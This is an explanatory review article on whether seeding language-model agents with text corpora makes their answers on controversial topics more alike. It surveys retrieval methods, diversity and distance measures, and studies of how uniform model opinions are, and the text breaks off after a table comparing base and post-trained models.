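# Starting language-model agents from a text corpus: does it make their answers on controversial topics more alike?

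## What it means to start an agent from a text corpus

Corpus-grounded initialisation, or corpus seeding, means giving a language-model agent beliefs, memories or a profile from a body of text, such as social-media posts, interview transcripts, survey answers or news articles, before the agent answers a question or talks to other agents. Researchers use groups of these agents as stand-ins for a public. They put a question about abortion or immigration to a few dozen or a few thousand agents and treat the answers as a rough estimate of how people might respond. The estimate is of little use unless the agents differ from one another roughly as people do. In *SCIOMIND*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce ScioMind, a simulation of policy debates, and ask, among other questions, whether beliefs from a corpus "constrain agents to produce more fixed and homogeneous responses" or allow more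 diversity in beliefs and in ways of framing an issue.

### Models, prompts and personas

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that after "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, while after "Can you eat" the order reverses. The model is a conditional distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A program draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete, so the same text can lead to many different continuations. The text before the next token is the context, and the part of it that a user or researcher supplies is the prompt. Passages placed in a prompt affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and they leave the model itself unchanged.

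In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, more than 45 terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-3. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This second stage also seems to give the model opinions. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier experiments that models tuned on human feedback tend to keep one stance whatever kind of person they play. The position a model tends to take without any seed text is its model prior. Copies of one model share this prior, as *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) points out. Twenty-five agents on the same model are therefore close to one respondent asked 25 times, until something in their prompts makes them answer differently.

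An agent usually starts from a persona, a description of whom the model should speak as. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared personas with different amounts of detail. The simplest was a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher." More detailed versions added name, age, race and place, then income, religion and politics, and finally a biography of about 150 words. Corpus seeding replaces or extends the persona, which a researcher can make up, with text from another source.

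An agent is a model plus a program that stores a persona and a memory and decides when to call the model. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later simulations follow. It filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each of which began as one paragraph. John Lin's paragraph described a pharmacy shopkeeper, his wife and son, and what he thought of his neighbours. The program split it at the semicolons and stored each piece as a separate memory, then added whatever John later saw, did or heard to the same list. From time to time the model received the latest hundred records and drew general conclusions from them, which the program added to the list as new memories. A conclusion based on a sentence from the original paragraph can therefore still shape answers long after that sentence has stopped appearing in prompts. The short description of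 a character's personality stays in every prompt, while the selection of memories changes, according to the course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### How a program picks the passages

A large corpus does not fit into a prompt, so most systems use retrieval-augmented generation to select parts of it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced this method for factual questions in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A program prepares the corpus once by splitting it into chunks, encoding each chunk as a vector (a list of numbers), and storing the vectors with the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) presents this procedure as a short algorithm. The encoder is a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words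 each.

When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the program looks for the stored vectors nearest to it. Nearness is the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine similarity, as *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains. For a question q and a passage d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The program takes the top few passages, five or ten in the original training runs, and joins them to the question. The model then predicts its answer from the combined text.

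Changing the retrieved passages can change a system's answers even when the model is not retrained. Lewis and colleagues built one index from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, then asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed in between. It named the right person about 70% of the time with the index from the right year. With the wrong index, it was right for 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. But this model had learned to rely on retrieved passages, and the questions were factual, so passages alone would probably have less effect on an assistant with a settled position on abortion.

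Park and colleagues scored each of an agent's memories for importance and recency as well as for relevance, measured by similarity to the current situation. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, and the recency score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. They scaled the three scores to the same range and added them up. A seed memory that the program doesn't retrieve therefore gradually ranks lower than the agent's newer experiences.

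### One agent and one question

Dana is an invented agent, a 44-year-old school bus driver in Ohio. The corpus is a collection of posts about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had legalised abortion nationwide. Dana's file holds six of these posts, all by one author. Dana gets the same question that Fadel and colleagues put to their agents: "Should abortion be broadly protected, or more restricted? Explain your reasoning." The program compares the question with each post and keeps the three most similar. The similarities are also invented.

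| Post in Dana's file | Similarity | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Catholic and would never have an abortion. I still don't want a senator deciding for my neighbor." | 0.78 | yes |
| "The hospital sent my sister home twice in the middle of a miscarriage. The abortion law had their lawyers spooked." | 0.71 | yes |
| "Saw my niece's 20-week scan today. Nobody can tell me an abortion that late is nothing." | 0.69 | yes |
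| "Our clinic closed in August. The next one is four hours away." | 0.58 | no |
| "Diesel is up again and they want two more routes out of us." | 0.12 | no |
| "Need a bake sale recipe that survives a hot bus." | 0.05 | no |

The model then receives this text and nothing else:

> You are Dana, 44, a school bus driver in Ohio. Answer as Dana would, in a few sentences.
>
> Things you have written before:
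>
> "I'm Catholic and would never have an abortion. I still don't want a senator deciding for my neighbor."
>
> "The hospital sent my sister home twice in the middle of a miscarriage. The abortion law had their lawyers spooked."
>
> "Saw my niece's 20-week scan today. Nobody can tell me an abortion that late is nothing."
>
> Question: Should abortion be broadly protected, or more restricted? Explain your reasoning.

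A likely answer favours broad protection for abortion, with some unease about late abortions, and mentions the sister. Stance, the agent's position on the question, is usually scored from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and this answer might score +0.6. The similarity score ignores which side a post takes, so retrieval returns the post about the scan as well as the one about the miscarriage. Retrieval also determines which reasons the agent sees. Here it leaves out the post about the closed clinic, and so the argument about distance, which Dana's author cared enough about to post.

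The three posts could instead come from a volunteer at an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If Dana's prompt gives a stance of +0.6 without any posts, the new posts have a stance of −0.6, and the answer with them comes out at −0.3, then the stance has moved 0.9 of the 1.2 between the model prior and the seed text. That fraction, three quarters, is the context weight. It is 0 when the posts don't change the stance and 1 when the answer takes the same stance as the posts.

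### Four ways for a corpus to enter

The program stores Dana's posts in memory and retrieves a few passages for each question. ScioMind does the same with a social-media corpus, retrieving four memories at a time. The passages the model receives therefore depend on the question, and a large part of the agent's file may never reach it.

Researchers can also skip the selection and put a person's whole record into the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an automated voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a model each participant's transcript, which averaged 6,491 words, and told it to imitate that person. No text is dropped for falling below a cut-off, so the closed clinic would have stayed in the prompt. However, each agent requires a real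 person who will talk at length, and the interview and first round of surveys and experiments cost $60 per participant.

Another method keeps much less of the text, reducing it to a stated belief. Chuang and colleagues started from a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 contested statements, such as the claim that states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths per head. They wrote one respondent's rating of one statement into the system message (the part of the prompt that sets the agent's role before any questions) and then asked the agent about other statements. Their beliefs came from questionnaires, but a program can also extract a belief from prose, as ScioMind does when it derives an agent's starting belief from its seeded memories. This method would reduce Dana's whole file to a line like "You believe that abortion should be broadly protected." The model would have to supply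 the reasons for that stance, and it may well supply the same ones for twenty agents given the same line.

The last route is to train the model further on the corpus. *CommunityLM* (2022) did this with GPT-2, a small early model, using tweets from Democratic and Republican communities. When prompted about Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who advised the White House on Covid-19, the Democratic version favoured "hero" and the Republican version "liar" and "joke". After this training, the prompt needs no seed text. But the training affects every agent that runs on the model, so a population with several camps needs several models, or personas strong enough to bring out different parts of what one model has learned.

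### Shared and individual seeding

However the text is supplied, a researcher has to decide which parts to give each agent. Shared seeding gives all agents the same passages, while individual seeding gives each agent its own, usually from one person or one side of a dispute.

Shared seeding is easy to mistake for individual seeding in a retrieval system. Suppose 25 agents have different personas and separate memories, but the researcher fills each memory by running the same query on the same collection. Every search returns the same posts, so the seeding is shared. To make it individual, the researcher has to limit each agent's search to posts from one author or one camp. Some systems fall in between. If the query includes the persona as well as the topic, a nurse and an accountant may get passages that only partly overlap.

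The word "prior" causes a similar confusion. Yang and colleagues use "corpus-derived priors" to mean beliefs that an agent starts with because the corpus supplied them. A model prior is a belief the model has without the corpus, and the two can be opposed. If 25 seeded agents all favour broad protection, the corpus may have been one-sided, or it may have been mixed and failed to shift them from the model prior. The answers would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a run without seed text.

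### Why researchers seed agents, and what they expect

The practice began when Argyle and colleagues described real respondents to American surveys to GPT-3 in a few first-person lines each, such as "Racially, I am white. I am male. Financially, I am upper-class." They called the result a silicon sample. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as the human respondents had done, and 2,873 judges guessed that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the machine lists came from people. Synthetic surveys of this sort have since spread through psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). Researchers use them to test questionnaires, policies or products before paying for a human sample.

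Demographic lines tend to compress the variety of answers within a population, and the usual remedy is longer text. *Anamnesis* (2026), a survey platform, replaces the lines with life stories of several paragraphs, though it samples these from pretrained models rather than taking them from real people. Text is also useful in simulations of social media and policy debates, where agents must argue as well as choose answers. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional mathematical models of opinion reduced a view to a yes or no or a point on a scale and largely left out written arguments. Agents that read and write can exchange such arguments.

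One expectation is that a corpus makes the agents more uniform. A model continues the text it is given, and Argyle and colleagues even test the quality of a simulation by whether responses follow the form, tone and content of the context. Agents given the same passages should therefore give similar answers for similar reasons. Similarity search adds to the effect because it favours posts closest to the wording of the question and leaves out unusual ones. Adding more text about a person may not prevent this. When Yao added name, age, race, gender and place to a one-line occupation, the distance between the agents' opinions fell on three of seven models. Yao added persona details rather than passages from a corpus, so the result only casts doubt on the general idea that more input means more variety. Homogenisation can mean a fall in stance spread (how far apart the positions lie) or in framing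 variety (how many different reasons, values and aspects of the issue come up), and on this view seeding could reduce both.

The rival expectation is that a corpus with many voices can hardly make agents more alike, and may make them differ more, because the model prior already makes agents without seed text lean the same way. Yao's results also give this some support. The one-line occupation alone widened the range of opinions on all seven models, and on most of them it accounted for more than half of the full biography's effect. Retrieved text can also make a model's wording more varied. When Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz questions, 54% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 32% for the same kind of generator without retrieval and 90% for human writers. Varied wording in quiz questions is very different from varied opinion, but a corpus of real posts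 does contain things an assistant would seldom come up with unprompted, such as a bus driver whose sister was sent home twice by a hospital. Agents could draw on such details for their reasons while all staying on the same side, which would increase framing variety but not stance spread.

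## How sameness and variety of responses are measured

Researchers who call a group of agents homogeneous may mean that the agents take similar stances, that they give similar reasons, that each agent gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, or that the group's answers are closer together than those of real people. Each property needs its own measure, because a corpus could raise one and lower another.

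### Two groups of six agents

Suppose two groups of six agents answer the question "Should the government provide health insurance for everyone?" In Group A, three agents are strongly in favour (+0.8) and three are strongly against (−0.8), but all six base their arguments on what health care costs a family. Those in favour expect smaller medical bills, while those against expect the extra taxes to cost more than the bills. In Group B, all six are moderately in favour (+0.5), each for a different reason: fairness, fewer untreated infections, freedom to change jobs, relief for small employers, emptier emergency rooms and less paperwork for doctors.

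| | Stances | Reasons | Stance variance | Stance entropy | Framing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | three at +0.8, three at −0.8 | one | 0.64 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Group B | six at +0.5 | six | 0 | 0 bits | 2.58 bits |

Group B's stances are as uniform as possible, as are Group A's reasons. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) draw a related distinction in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, where they argue that a system can represent every social group and still offer only a small part of what those groups know.

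### Stance spread

The usual measure of stance spread is the variance. For n agents with stances x₁, …, xₙ and average x̄,

σ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The variance is the average of the agents' squared distances from the group's average. In Group A the average is 0 and every agent is 0.8 away from it, so the variance is 0.64. On a scale from −1 to +1, the variance can't exceed 1, which it reaches when half the agents are at each end.

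Researchers give variance different names. Fadel and colleagues define homogenisation as a fall in variance, so they count a high value as diversity. Yang and colleagues call the same quantity polarisation. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) found nine meanings of that word in the research literature, some of which conflict. Variance is a measure of what they call dispersion. Under another meaning, coverage, a society is polarised when its opinions occupy only a few narrow bands of the scale. By that definition, Group B, whose members agree completely, is more polarised than Group A.

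Shannon entropy is a different way to describe the stances. The researcher divides the scale into bins, finds the share p of agents in each bin c, and computes

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

Entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, about which bin a randomly chosen agent falls into. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 0 when all agents share a bin and highest when they are spread evenly across the bins. With the five bins that Yang and colleagues use, the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

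Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the occupied bins are. If five equal bins cover the scale, one boundary lies at +0.2. Three agents at +0.15 and three at +0.25 then have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as Group A, although their variance is only 0.0025. If all six move up by 0.1, they are all in one bin and the entropy drops to 0, although they disagree as much as before. Bramson and colleagues give the same warning about using bins to measure coverage. The two measures can also change differently over time. When Yang and colleagues simulated a debate about Australia's social media ban, entropy fell from about 2.3 to 1.3 bits while variance stayed low.

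Neither variance nor entropy shows where on the scale a group stands. Both are zero whether all six agents are at 0 or all six are at +1. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the share of agents at least 0.6 from neutral, which is 100% in Group A and 0% in Group B. Fadel and colleagues average the distance from neutral, which is 0.8 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B.

### Framing variety

The entropy formula also works for reasons, with p_c as the share of agents who give reason c. Group A scores 0 and Group B scores log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. The result depends on how finely the coder sorts the reasons. If the coder puts three of Group B's reasons under "economy" and the other three under "public health and fairness", Group B scores only 1 bit.

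A count of reasons can also miss differences between agents. Yang and colleagues report "rationale tag diversity", the number of distinct reasoning tags each agent produces, averaged over the agents. The average is 3 whether all agents use the same three tags or each uses three tags that no other agent uses. A rise in this measure would therefore mean that agents give more kinds of reason on average, but it would not prove that their reasoning differs more from one agent to another.

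Embeddings, the vectors that retrieval systems use to compare texts, make a fixed list of reasons unnecessary. A program turns each opinion i into a vector vᵢ and computes the mean pairwise cosine distance,

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

Yao uses the average distance between two opinions picked at random as the main measure, since it doesn't grow just because a group produces more opinions.

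The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates how many distinct opinions a group has. The program puts the cosine similarities of all pairs into an n × n table K, divides it by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These add up to 1 and can be read as the shares of the collection that lie along separate directions of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

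VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A collection of six identical opinions scores 1, and one of six completely dissimilar opinions scores 6. A score of 3 means the collection is as diverse as three opinions with nothing in common.

Two collections of opinions can have the same mean pairwise distance but different Vendi scores. Suppose six opinions form two groups of three, with identical opinions within each group and a cosine similarity of 0 between groups. Nine of the 15 pairs have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0, so the mean distance is 0.6. Six opinions with a cosine similarity of 0.4 for every pair also have a mean distance of 0.6. The Vendi score is 2 for the first collection and about 4.5 for the second.

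Because of such differences, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They then tested how well each of 21 measures ranked the sets, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure, graph entropy, averaged 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did only about half as well on these sentences as on simulated data, and its performance changed with the embedding model. A few hundred opinions on one question are a different kind of collection, so these results are a reason to report a second measure alongside mean distance, not to discard results that rest on it.

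A more serious weakness of embeddings for controversial topics is that they can give opposite opinions similar vectors. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, point out that standard models do this with the two sentences in their title, because both are about liking the same food. Telling the model which side to look for doesn't solve the problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed an embedding model to find arguments on one side of a claim, and in one test 39.7% of what it returned was on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on pairs of opposed arguments cut this to 2%, but the model then returned more arguments about the wrong topic.

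An ordinary embedding model would therefore probably place Group A's six answers close together, even though the group is evenly split. Cosine distance and the Vendi score are better suited to measuring how much the framing varies than how far apart the stances are, and a low value on either is poor evidence that agents agree.

### One agent asked many times

An agent's answer can also vary from run to run, because the program draws each token at random. But when Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave Euclid's proof every time, although at least 200 proofs are known. Across 100 requests to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on a reference list.

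For stances, repeated runs allow a researcher to split the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance of the agents' average stances + average variance within each agent.

Suppose six agents have no settled view, and each answers +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. In a single run, the variance of their answers will usually be above 0.5, and in nearly a third of runs they will split three against three, like Group A. But over many runs every agent averages close to 0, so the variance comes from each agent's answer changing between runs, not from lasting differences between agents.

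Seed text could make each agent's own answers vary less while making the agents differ more from one another, if each receives a different author's posts. The question in the ScioMind study, whether a corpus makes responses "more fixed and homogeneous", therefore combines two outcomes that need not occur together. A simulation that runs each population only once can't separate them.

### From free text to a number

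Agents answer in sentences, so most of these measures depend on another model to read the answers. Fadel and colleagues gave a scoring model the question, a description of the two sides and one agent's text, but not the agent's role or assigned stance. The model had to quote the phrase that showed the agent's position and then choose one of seven labels, from "strongly against" to "strongly for". The researchers coded these labels from −1 to +1 in steps of a third.

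One author labelled 1,473 of the texts by hand. The scorer chose the same label for 61.8% of them and was at most one step away for 92.5%. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.777 overall but 0.698 for abortion. Because only one person labelled the texts by hand, it is unknown how often two people would have disagreed.

The scorer's errors also tended towards the extremes, and its label was the more extreme one in 391 of the 562 disagreements. This can inflate stance spread considerably. For example, if half the agents are moderately for a policy and half moderately against, the variance is 0.44, but a scorer that moves everyone one step outwards would give 1. Consistent with this, the labels that the agents chose for themselves gave lower average variances than the scorer's in every condition.

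Other scoring prompts produce different errors. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), Licht, Sarkar and colleagues asked five models released in 2024 to rate political texts from 1 to 9. The ratings clustered on a few values (one model gave most campaign advertisements a 1 or an 8), and different models often rated the same text differently. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes models that avoid the ends of the scale, which would make a group look less spread out than it is. Because scoring can overstate or understate the spread, researchers need to check the scorer against human labels for each new task.

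Licht and colleagues got better results than with simple ratings by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a rating of 6 a probability of 0.7 and a rating of 7 a probability of 0.3, the text scores 6.3. Having models compare texts in pairs and deriving a scale from the outcomes also worked better than simple ratings. Such a scale orders the texts but has no built-in neutral point, so by itself it can't show which agents are for a policy and which are against.

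To measure framing variety, Yao had a model extract atomic opinions, which are self-contained sentences that someone could agree or disagree with. Without this step, a remark such as "I agree with your point" would make a discussion look different from an interview for reasons unrelated to opinion. Human annotators checked 398 samples and judged 98.2% of the extracted opinions correct. When a different model did the extraction, the experimental conditions ranked in almost the same order of diversity.

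But precision doesn't account for what the model missed, and the extraction instructions excluded factual statements and descriptions of the persona. If Dana's answer mentions the sister's miscarriage, the extractor would probably drop that sentence and keep only the opinion drawn from it. The measure could therefore understate the variety that a corpus adds.

The Vendi score tends to rise with the number of opinions in a collection. In Yao's single-answer condition, agents without a persona produced an average of 338 opinions per question, while agents with full biographies produced 204. Yao therefore repeatedly drew equal-sized samples before comparing groups.

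### Distance from human answers

A wider spread of answers is not always more realistic. Variance is highest when half the agents are at one extreme and half at the other, and few real publics are divided that way. Measures of framing variety can give higher scores to implausible or irrelevant opinions, as Yao acknowledges. They also show only which views occur, not whether each view is as common among agents as among people.

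A comparison with people needs a distance between two distributions. One choice is the Wasserstein distance. If F(x) is the share of agents with a stance of x or lower, and G(x) is the same share among people, then

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that the agents' stances would have to move to match the human distribution. For two groups of the same size, it equals the average gap between paired stances when both groups are sorted from lowest to highest and paired in order.

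If six people answer the insurance question with stances of 0, +0.2, +0.4, +0.6, +0.8 and +1, their variance is 0.12. Group B, which has no spread, is 0.3 away from them, while Group A, which has far more spread than they do, is 0.57 away. In a divided public with stances of −1, −0.8, −0.6, +0.6, +0.8 and +1, Group A is closer, at 0.13, and Group B is 0.8 away.

Agents can have the same variance as a human sample and still hold different stances. If six agents take exactly the opposite stances to the first six people, from −1 to 0, their variance is also 0.12, but the distance is 1. A scorer's bias can also distort the measured distance. On abortion, the scorer that Fadel and colleagues used placed texts 0.109 too far towards "against" on average. A constant shift of that size would leave the variance unchanged, but it could raise or lower the measured distance to a human sample by up to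 0.109.

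## How uniform model opinions are without a corpus

Whether seed text makes agents' opinions more or less alike depends on how much the agents would differ without it. Models without seed text use far fewer arguments than people, and some give almost all the probability to one option on most survey questions. How uniform their opinions are depends on the model, the prompt and the people researchers compare them with.

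### Arguments in public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same debate questions. The human essays came from two American publications that invited several writers to respond to the same question. *The New York Times* supplied 1,039 responses from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words, and *Boston Review* supplied 448 from 61 forums, with a median of 1,150 words. The researchers left out debates that depended heavily on fast-changing events. They collected 23,381 essays from five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. These were leading models in the first half of 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones.

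In the basic condition, a model received only the debate question, with no persona or source text, and answered it several times. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay and judged whether two arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, its judgements matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument counts as unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group.

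Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues compared samples of equal size. For a group of n arguments, where argument i overlaps with dᵢ others, the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of m is

U_m = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if one of eight writers shares an argument with one other writer, that argument is unique in 43% of the samples of five that include it.

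| Share of arguments that are unique | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious purification or about how cultures differ in what they consider clean. Across the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human writer had argued. The supporting arguments differed in both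 number and kind. People more often cited a specific case or a concrete measure, while models relied on general principles and hedged claims.

The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates how much less varied models are than the public. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative main argument before comparing the five models, so rarer arguments among those answers didn't count. Editors who commission a debate also have good reason to pick writers who will say different things, so 25 randomly chosen Americans would probably repeat one another more often than these writers did.

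Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The *New York Times* series ended in 2018, so the models may have seen its essays in training. But the gap was still large, though smaller than in the full set, in the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, where 84.0% of human main arguments and 35.6% of the models' were unique. Some of those forums were published after the training cutoffs of three of the models.

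These figures all concern variety in framing. The models looked more like people in their stances. In the 97 *New York Times* debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of model essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of human essays, and 63.4% of model essays took a strong position for or against it, compared with 76.1% of human essays. However, these percentages pool all 97 debates, so they don't show how much stances varied within a debate. Five models that always agreed with one another could produce the same totals by supporting some propositions and opposing others.

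### Answers to everyday requests

Models also resemble one another on nonpolitical requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They reported 25 of the models in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

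A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a good comparison. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a reference for the scale, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Among all pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured with a sampling method meant to add variety, 61.2% exceeded 0.8. Part of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

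In the best-known example, models are asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters in the answers, one about a river and the other about a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many different images. But the river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither group has usable human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The results therefore show that models concentrate on a few ideas, but not that they do so more than people. *Argument Collapse* provides the comparison with people for public debates.

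### Survey answers from earlier models

Early research on model opinions relied on polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all older than GPT-4. They compared the probability that each model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it. Their score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible. All 60 demographic groups they examined, including Mormons and people over 65, matched the American public as a whole more closely than any model did.

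One of the newest models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. A simulated public of identical agents on this model would show almost no variation in stance. The model's answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, but lacked the disagreement within each group. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Republicans or Jewish people, most moved somewhat closer to that group, but they still matched some groups much better than others.

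Averages can hide this lack of variety. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the age, race, income, party and other characteristics of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, and asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each person would. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average. For the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other side, the model's average was less than five points from the human one. But its standard deviation was 16.1 points, compared with 31.4 for the real respondents, so its variance was about a quarter of theirs. The simulated respondents also disliked their political opponents more than the real ones did. Running the same prompts three months later gave a different distribution.

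Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found too little variety in free text as well. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. For each group and question, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model answering as a member of that group. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When answers were sorted into five categories, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. People categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', which could explain part of this difference. But the models' answers also varied less when measured by distances between embeddings, which require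 no categories.

All of these models are now obsolete, and there is some evidence that claims have become more varied across model generations. *Argument Collapse* extended the comparison with people to models from 2026 and to whole essays. Other recent research compares the same model before and after post-training, which helps separate the possible causes of the uniformity.

### Frequent views in the training text

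Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce opinions that are common in its training text. In *Cognitive Filter Bubble*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues suggest that the dominant view on a topic in that text may become the model's default. They showed three small models from 2023 and 2024 (Mixtral-8x7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) short texts for and against five causes and asked for an opinion. All three models mostly supported abortion, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and mostly opposed the death penalty. They differed only on nuclear energy. These results fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because the researchers didn't examine the training text and post-training may also have influenced the models' opinions.

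Wang and colleagues attribute the uniformity to the training objective, which they think discourages varied answers by rewarding the more likely one. They point out that Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers also varied too little, although its makers had removed moralising examples from its training data. However, that model was still trained on chatbot answers after pretraining, so its results can't show the effect of pretraining alone.

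This explanation also has a theoretical problem. Cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the training data. If 60% of comparable texts support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.6 has a lower loss than one that gives it 0.99. Pretraining can therefore explain why a model favours views that are common online and underrepresents those of people who rarely write there, but it does not readily explain why a model would give a disputed answer a probability of 99%.

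### Narrowing during post-training

Post-training is a better explanation for such extreme answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three open models from 2025 with their base models, which had completed pretraining but not post-training, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The researchers distinguish two tasks. In emulation, which agent simulations depend on, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option.

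The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, where lower is better. An even split across the four options would score 0.582.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

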